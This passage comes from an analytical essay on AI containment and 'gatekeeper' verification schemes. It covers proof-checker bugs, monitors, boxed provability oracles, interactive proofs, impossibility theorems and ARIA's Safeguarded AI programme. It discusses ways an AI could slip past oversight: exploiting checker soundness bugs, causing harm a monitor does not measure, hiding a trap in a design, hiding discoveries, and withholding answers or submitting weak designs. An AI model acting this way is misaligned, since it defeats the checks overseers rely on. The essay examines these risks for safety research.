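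Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, has had similar trouble. It must check that recursive definitions eventually stop, because one that runs forever can be used to "prove" anything. Rocq's developers fixed a fault in this check in September 2025 (Rocq, 2025). Red Hat (2026) recorded another in August 2026, which version 9.2.0 fixes. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a different way to prove False and lists no fix. In both 2026 cases, Rocq's command for auditing a proof's assumptions reported nothing unusual.

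Software around a kernel can mislead people even if the kernel is sound. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows Lean apparently approving a short, meaningless proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. The fault was in a function that cuts up strings of text, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an earlier bug let one of Lean's proof-writing commands report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the usual way.

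A certificate can also exploit bugs in the checker itself. *Keel* (2026) studies BCF, a modern relative of Necula and Lee's system, which checks certificates for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The researchers gave about 64 million altered certificates to BCF's checker and to their own verified one. Among the bugs they found, three let a certificate make BCF's checker read from an invalid memory address, causing a kernel error. The smallest such certificate is 180 bytes long. The verified checker avoids these bugs because its correctness theorem covers every possible input, including nonsense.

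The Lean developers fixed the bugs they learned of, and each repair is permanent, whereas no one can permanently fix a human guard's gullibility. The developers also note that the August bugs needed deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. That reassures mathematicians but doesn't help a gatekeeper, because every proof it receives comes from an untrusted source.

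Training may make the problem worse. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether AI models will exploit such flaws. Max, who bets that they will, argues that companies are training models by rewarding proofs that a checker accepts, and that such training regularly produces cheating. His argument applies to Dalrymple's workflow, where a rejection leads to more training. But Max's prediction is still a forecast, and a small checker that people have proved correct would leave far less to exploit than Lean's kernel does.

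### The case against modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the world model is the weakest part of the plan. Proofs apply to systems of symbols. For physical systems, he expects guarantees only about rough approximations, over short periods.

One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing computer's design contained no errors under any permitted input. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk. The tool did not protect against the rest, such as a defective transistor.

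Dickson thinks the threats that worry people most are much harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about the body's initial state. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping a cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole.

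He adds that even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser would not assure its buyer that the machine on the bench was the one the proof described. Checking would take repeated physical inspection, so strangers could not rely on exchanging certificates alone, as hoped.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds took part in the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape and was offered co-authorship, but he did not believe its core claims. He calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be both feasible and tight enough to be useful. He also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and about powerful near-future AI when asked why it matters. He would welcome a demonstration, and he supports adding formal tools to current practice.

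### Accuracy without exactness

In reply to these critics, Ammann first distinguishes an accurate model from an exact one. The model used in a safety proof has to be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature is 20, although it is far from exact.

She applies this to Dickson's virus. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to model whether any pair could let the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of cell membrane about a hundred nanometres in radius. Nobody has to predict how often a patient will cough. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since an overapproximation usually rules out some safe cases.

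This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, but it works partly by narrowing the specification. Dickson had pointed out that a sequence could also do harm if someone used gene-editing tools to insert it directly into human DNA. A test for viral entry wouldn't detect that. Designers who avoid a difficult model by choosing an easier property have to check each time which harms the new property leaves out.

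Steve Omohundro narrowed the task further when he answered the critics. For DNA synthesis, he had in mind that a biosafety board would approve a list of permitted sequences, and a proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. That is much more plausible, because the proof concerns a machine that engineers can design for the purpose. The board would still have to judge the biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that every approach to safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it gives auditors something definite to examine, but the assumptions can still be wrong.

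Their other reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, people can build accurate enough models of it. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to predict the world well along only one path, while a safety model has to cover every path the AI might take. The AI's predictions may also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can audit.

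### Whether a monitor can act in time

Ammann also relies on short approval periods and on a monitor that can hand control to the backup. She mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. Its builders modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody had proved how large the simulation's error could be, but a monitor could detect if the ball stopped behaving as predicted.

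Even someone who believes in the guarantee has good reason to keep checking the model, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but argues that it would be pointless if one really believed in the guarantee. His objection works better against the name "guaranteed safe AI". One researcher in the field conceded that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the method is only one imperfect layer among several.

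Short approvals limit how long an error can last, but they don't help when the error causes harm right away. In the heavy rain, the reservoir passes its limit within the first hour.

A monitor prevents irreversible harm only if

time to notice + time to respond < time until the harm

and if the response works in the conditions that the model got wrong. Suppose that at level 80 the AI adds its 6 units evenly over the hour while rain falls at 9 units an hour. The level rises by a unit every four minutes and would pass 90 after 40 minutes. The model permits up to 4 units of rain in an hour, however fast they fall, so a monitor can't be sure that the model is wrong until more than 4 units have fallen. That takes about 27 minutes, and the level is then almost 87. If the backup takes over at once, the water still rises by 3 units an hour and passes 90 about 67 minutes later.

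The monitor has gained nearly an hour, in which people could open a spillway or warn the town. But it hasn't kept the water below the limit, because its backup depended on the same false assumption. A drain of 11 units an hour would have kept the water below the limit. Designers should therefore prove the backup safe under much worse conditions than the main model allows.

Other harms leave less time to respond. If an AI sends a password to a stranger or a laboratory releases a virus, a monitor that detects it a second later can't undo it. A monitor can also miss slow harms if it doesn't measure their effects. A water-level gauge in a reservoir would detect an unexpected stream flowing in, because the level would rise too fast, but it wouldn't detect a poison. An AI that knows what the monitor measures can look for ways to cause harm that the monitor would miss.

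### AIs that could discover new physics

Ammann limits her claim to AIs that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A sound overapproximation can allow for unknown values of something its designers know about, such as rain, but not for the effects of a mechanism that nobody has discovered. An AI that found such a mechanism would have a strategy that no auditor could have put in the model.

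The words "by computation alone" matter because a gatekeeper could refuse an AI's requests for experiments but cannot control what the AI works out inside the box.

A world model based on physics might seem more reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that some world models could be formally verified simplifications of the known laws of physics. The specification would also forbid the AI from pushing a system into conditions where those laws might fail. They acknowledge that this would take an immense amount of computation. Omohundro is confident in physics as a foundation because he regards the laws that govern everyday matter as completely known.

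Even if he is right, an AI doesn't need new physics to defeat a world model. Rain of 9 units an hour obeys the known laws of physics, and so does an electrical disturbance that flips a bit in a computer's memory. An AI well below Ammann's limit could exploit an ordinary fact that the designers left out of the model. It is also hard to test whether an AI has passed the limit, because an AI that had discovered a new effect could hide it until it had a use for it.

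## Whether anything useful passes the gate

Early critics suspected that any box strict enough to be safe would restrict the AI too much for it to be useful. Yudkowsky later made this suspicion more specific by describing a box he thought might contain an AI and asking what anyone would use it for.

### The provability oracle

He presents the idea as a conversation between Alice, who wants to confine an AI, and Bob, who doubts that it will help. Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that this is safe only if the builders manage to make answering questions the AI's only goal. Alice responds by adding physical restrictions, and Bob looks for a gap in each.

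She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the currents in its chips also give off radio waves. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about people. Bob thinks the AI could still deduce a lot from its own code. She cuts its answers to a few bits, and when Bob points out that the timing of a reply can also carry information, she fixes the time of the reply.

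Bob then asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world past the dangers of AI. The answer takes only one bit, but nobody can check it, and an AI with bad aims would name whichever policy suited it.

In Alice's last version, nobody has to trust the answer. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for set theory. A verifier reads the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then burns up in thermite. Bob concedes that this "might actually work" but calls it useless.

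Bob has two independent reasons. One is that proving theorems would not avert the danger. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Bob accepts that mathematicians would benefit, but he wants a use of AI that would protect the world from the next AI, which may have no box. Speaking as a researcher at MIRI, he estimates that the oracle would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but MIRI's own work only a week or a month ahead, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove.

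Alice therefore suggests letting the AI propose theorems, and Bob objects that this reopens a channel that can carry a lot of information. An AI that outlines a design for a new AI could hide a trap in it, and a valid proof of a theorem about the design might not reveal it. The AI also gets far more choice over what it sends, since a 1,000-character statement in a 64-symbol alphabet can carry up to 6,000 bits, compared with one bit for the verifier's verdict.

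One option between these extremes is for people to write 1,000 candidate theorems themselves and ask the AI about each. The AI can withhold a proof it has found, but it can't get a false theorem past a sound verifier. If 300 of the candidates are provable, it can send at most 300 bits by choosing which ones to prove.

Bob's estimate about MIRI is plausible, but it describes a young field whose researchers were still working out their definitions. People who verify software often know exactly what they want to prove. The seL4 team had already written their specification, and they would have learned most of what they wanted to know from a single 1 from the oracle. A 0 would have been less helpful, because it wouldn't have shown where the bug was or whether the AI had tried.

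### The Riemann hypothesis in 2026

In November 2026, AI helped to settle Alice's example, the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a 17-million-line proof in Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

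This is strong evidence for the part of Alice's plan that once looked most speculative. An AI can help prove a theorem that no one had managed to prove for more than 160 years, and programs can check a proof that no human fully understands. But Bob's objection still stands, because the proof did not make AI less dangerous. Yudkowsky took it as a warning, and compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium.

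Alice's oracle would have given mathematicians very little here. They had widely assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they wanted to know why. They now expect to spend months studying the proof for ideas, but Alice's verifier would have returned a 1 and destroyed the proof. Claude also wasn't in a box. It worked with Alpöge for about six weeks, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes, and he published the result.

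By contrast, people who use verified software want to know that the program is correct and rarely care how the proof goes, so one bit is worth much more to them.

The proof must still be of the right statement. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out that Lean confirms only the statement at the top of the file, and that somebody has to confirm that it matches the real problem. Mathlib already contained an agreed version of the Riemann hypothesis to compare with, but nobody has an agreed version of "this controller will not harm people".

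### Outputs that people can check

Yudkowsky generalised Bob's complaint in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in 2022. It lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He was looking for a "pivotal act", something a careful group could do with its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he thought slightly less would be enough.

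He claims that no output a human can check is powerful enough for this. The world is too complicated for people to trace the effects of an AI's output, so they can't judge a plan that powerful by reading it.

A proof checker can verify things that no person could, but only if somebody first states formally what the output should achieve. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) tries to build a reply on this by proposing to ask a boxed AI only questions with mathematically defined answers.

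The simplest version is Alice's oracle, extended to any yes-or-no question where a yes has an easily checked certificate. For many of these questions, including whether a network contains a large group of mutual friends, there is no known certificate like this for a no. The post therefore turns to interactive proofs, in which the verifier asks the AI a series of random questions.

In a standard illustration, a friend tells a colour-blind man that one of two balls is red and the other green, though they look identical to him. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The friend always knows if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers can therefore make the man confident that the colours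 differ, even though he can't see the difference.

Computer scientists have proved that exchanges like this can establish the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. One such problem is whether a player can force a win in a large version of certain board games.

The operators can use this to get a whole design without letting the AI choose it. Christiano's scheme for extracting proofs bit by bit failed because it treated the AI's silence as a no. An interactive proof avoids this problem because the AI has to prove a no as well.

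Suppose the valid designs are 011, 101 and 110, and the AI prefers that people build 110. The operators ask whether any valid design starts with 0, and the AI proves that one does. They ask about 00, and the AI proves that none starts that way, so the design must start with 01. They ask about 010, and the AI proves that it is invalid, which leaves 011. The AI could have stopped answering at any point, but it could not have led them to 110.

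Of the uses the post lists, designing software to a specification, finding security flaws and breaking encryption seem feasible but not pivotal. Designing molecular machines would be pivotal, but the post leaves open whether anyone can specify them mathematically. It names the lack of mathematical definitions as the main obstacle. Interactive proofs let people trust answers to harder questions but don't help them define those questions mathematically. Some answers, such as the key to a bank's encryption, are also dangerous because they are correct.

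The post also concedes that the plan could fail if the AI withholds answers. Suppose the operators ask for designs for three machines in turn and build the first one they get. An AI that wants them to build the third can withhold the first two. The operators could commit to a list of questions in advance, but they would then have to plan the whole pivotal act themselves. They could also replace an AI they suspect of holding back, if they could tell how hard the questions were.

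Yudkowsky's claim covers every possible output, and nobody has proved it. One counterexample would refute it, but the post doesn't include one that is completely specified.

### Programs that nobody can judge

A more general argument against containment comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They argue that strict containment would require simulating such a machine, and that this is impossible in theory as well as in practice.

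Haider explains in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that the argument rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Any harmless program P can be turned into a new program that runs P and, if P ever stops, opens the reservoir's floodgates on the town. The new program does harm exactly when P stops. An algorithm that could always distinguish harmful programs from safe ones could therefore determine which programs stop, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do that.

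This rules out a procedure that correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless. A gatekeeper doesn't need such a procedure, because it can refuse any program that lacks a certificate without determining whether the program is harmful.

The gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and open the floodgates if it finds one. The hypothesis is true, so the floodgates stay shut, but nobody could have given a gatekeeper the proof before November 2026. A program with no command for opening the floodgates would have passed immediately.

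Even with better mathematics, a gatekeeper that requires a proof of safety will reject some safe programs. If every safe program had such a proof, one could judge any program by running it one step at a time and, after each step, checking the next string on a list of all possible proofs. Eventually either the program would do harm or a proof of its safety would turn up. Turing showed that no procedure can judge every program correctly, so some safe programs have no proof. Adding axioms provides some of the missing proofs but never all of them.

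The argument gives no reason to think that people would miss the programs the gate rejects. It applies only to programs that may run without limit, and a reservoir controller can do a fixed number of calculations each hour and stop. An AI seeking approval can write programs with fixed limits like this. For a large neural network, the usual obstacle is instead that a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find.

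Haider concludes that people should give up on perfect containment and manage the risk with methods with a small error rate, including formal verification. That is sensible for the physical world, where every model may be wrong. But the halting problem is no reason to accept errors in the checking itself, because a checker can avoid false approvals by refusing more often.

### Safe, trusted and general

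Refusal has a cost even when the missing proof is easy for people to find. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define strictly:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
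- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof uses a system, A, that judges whether programs eventually stop and always gives the same answer to the same question. The proof then constructs a program, G, that queries A about whether G itself stops. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops immediately.

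A safe system can't answer that G stops, because that answer would make G run forever. So A gives some other answer, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. Since A fails on a problem that people can solve, it isn't an AGI by the paper's definition. The proof depends on trusting A, because an untrusted A might wrongly answer that G stops, and G would then run forever.

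This argument, unlike that of Alfonseca and colleagues, applies directly to systems that may abstain, including gatekeepers. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities, if safety means that the probabilities are well calibrated.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of AGI is demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single problem. People can also fail at something that others find easy. Bob can truthfully say "Alice will never say this sentence", but Alice can't say it without making it false, and nobody would think less of her intelligence for that. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions may be good enough in practice. Their idea of safety is also narrow, because a system that tells only the truth can still give someone a bank's encryption key.

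The programs in the proof refer to the system that judges them, which a power grid controller doesn't need to do. The limit might matter more if a gatekeeper had to approve its own replacement. Haider describes a related result, Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. People might therefore have to approve a new gatekeeper based on assumptions that the old one couldn't prove.

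### Power grids and clinical trials

None of these theorems shows how much valuable work a gatekeeper would let through. In his first thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple aimed to show that AI with quantitative safety guarantees could deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI while people built up defences against dangerous AI, and that this would take less than 15 years.

Unlike Bob's standard, this one doesn't require any single output to save the world, as long as the gatekept AI is profitable enough that its builders are willing to wait.

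The suggested applications included balancing power grids and optimising clinical trials. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand in principle and whose outcomes aren't too sensitive to the starting conditions. Ideally, they would be hard only because "there's just a lot of moving parts". He also preferred areas where companies hesitate to use AI because they can't rely on it. In those areas, a guarantee might lead companies to use AI for work it would otherwise not do at all.

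Each application was supposed to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year if people mastered it at scale, which is a lot for one project but little compared with the target. If unconstrained AI were worth £1 trillion a year, the 5 per cent target would be £50 billion, or a hundred applications worth £500 million each. A few well-chosen demonstrations would be only a start, because meeting the target requires a method that works across a large part of the economy.

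ARIA reports that one early team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and began working with industrial partners. This is useful evidence about what customers want, but it doesn't show that a gatekeeper can run a supply chain better than existing software.

### What ARIA stopped and what it kept

The programme was meant to answer sceptics who thought that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI proven to meet such a specification wouldn't be competitive, and that nobody would use one anyway. The machine-learning area was to address the doubt about competitiveness by training a controller with verified safety limits that still outperformed uncertified controllers on some important complex system, at least in simulation.

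ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for this work. In November 2025 it stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He expected that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and thought the selection process would probably have ended with no winner.

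The money went into tools instead, and by May 2026 cybersecurity had become the first application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet, such as those that power grids and water systems now use. ARIA would protect the grid's communications before anyone tried to let an AI balance it. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles. A separate partner would attack each finished system.

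This is discouraging for adoption, as is Ammann's doubt that a consensus on gatekeepers will come in time. But that doubt is one funder's judgement about politics, and it leaves open whether a company would use a gatekeeper that worked well.

The technical question is also open. Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning work because general AI was improving quickly, not because verified controllers had performed badly. A successful firewall would show that AI can help produce large proofs about software that people attack, but not that anyone can model a power grid accurately enough to prove a controller safe, or that the controller would be competitive. Ammann still lists energy and medical devices among later applications, so someone may still test this.

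### Builders who use no gatekeeper

Even a very useful gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it. In a 2021 discussion that MIRI published, Yudkowsky predicted that whatever a few careful projects did, somebody else would build a catastrophic AI between three months and two years later. He expected the fourth group to go ahead if the first three held back.

Dalrymple's target was an attempt to answer this kind of objection. An appendix to his thesis models two builders who each choose between safe and mainstream AI. A builder who chooses safe AI gets a fraction α₀ of the mainstream value for T years, and the full value after that. Money in the future counts for less, at a discount rate of 5.33 per cent a year, so γ = 1/1.0533 and the fraction that the builder keeps overall is

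α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

At the limits of the target, 5 per cent and 15 years, α is about 49 per cent. It would be 46 per cent if the safe AI earned nothing while the builders waited. Cutting the wait to 10 years raises α from 49 to 62 per cent, so in this model finishing sooner matters much more than reaching 5 per cent.

With a 30-year wait and 3 per cent of the value, which Dalrymple took to be the general perception, both builders in the model prefer to race. With 13 years and 6 per cent, each prefers not to race if it can rely on the other not to, and prefers to race otherwise. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

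Even if the programme had succeeded completely, cooperation would have been rational only for a builder who expected the other to cooperate. If the builders consider mainstream AI fairly safe, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other does. There are also more than two builders. If Yudkowsky is right that the careful groups have two years at most, a ten-year wait would need an agreement that lasted at least five times that long.

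Verified defences don't need an agreement, because a firewall without exploitable bugs resists an attacker's AI whether or not the attacker uses a gatekeeper. This makes ARIA's new direction a reasonable response to the failure of the old one. But these defences protect only against attacks on the verified software. They wouldn't stop an AI that persuaded an employee to hand over a password or helped somebody make a virus.

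The objection is therefore serious for any plan that relies on gatekeepers alone. But it also applies to an AI with perfectly benevolent goals, which would leave other builders free to make a dangerous AI unless it was powerful enough to stop them.

### An AI whose goals stay unsafe

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint about boxes, that they leave the AI's goals as they are, applies to gatekeepers too.

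Operators can limit the risk by keeping the untrusted model out of the finished product. In Dalrymple's workflow, they deploy only the approved controller, so they can switch off the more capable models that helped produce it. This works for a fixed task, but not for a job that keeps needing new ideas from the strongest model.

The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, still exist after the operators switch it off. Anyone who steals them can run the model without a gatekeeper, and its goals then matter as much as if nobody had confined it. Yudkowsky imagined intelligence agencies taking copies from one another. Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure environment, partly to prevent such leaks, but that is ordinary security, which no safety proof covers.

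His original plan also called for eventually releasing the full potential of superhuman agents, which he thought would be safe once verified systems could defend humanity well enough against rogue AI. Those defences would make the world more resistant to an AI with bad goals, but they wouldn't improve any AI's goals. Unless somebody had found a way to do that in the meantime, safety would depend on the defences continuing to hold as AI improved.

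The AI's goals also affect how useful it is while confined. Ammann's programme is designed so that nobody has to trust the AI blindly, but how far the programme's benefits depend on the AI being aligned and reliable is one of her open questions. She is also watching whether it is reasonable to assume that frontier models will stay steerable through 2030. An AI whose goals don't include helping can submit weak designs, and the check won't reveal that it could have done better.
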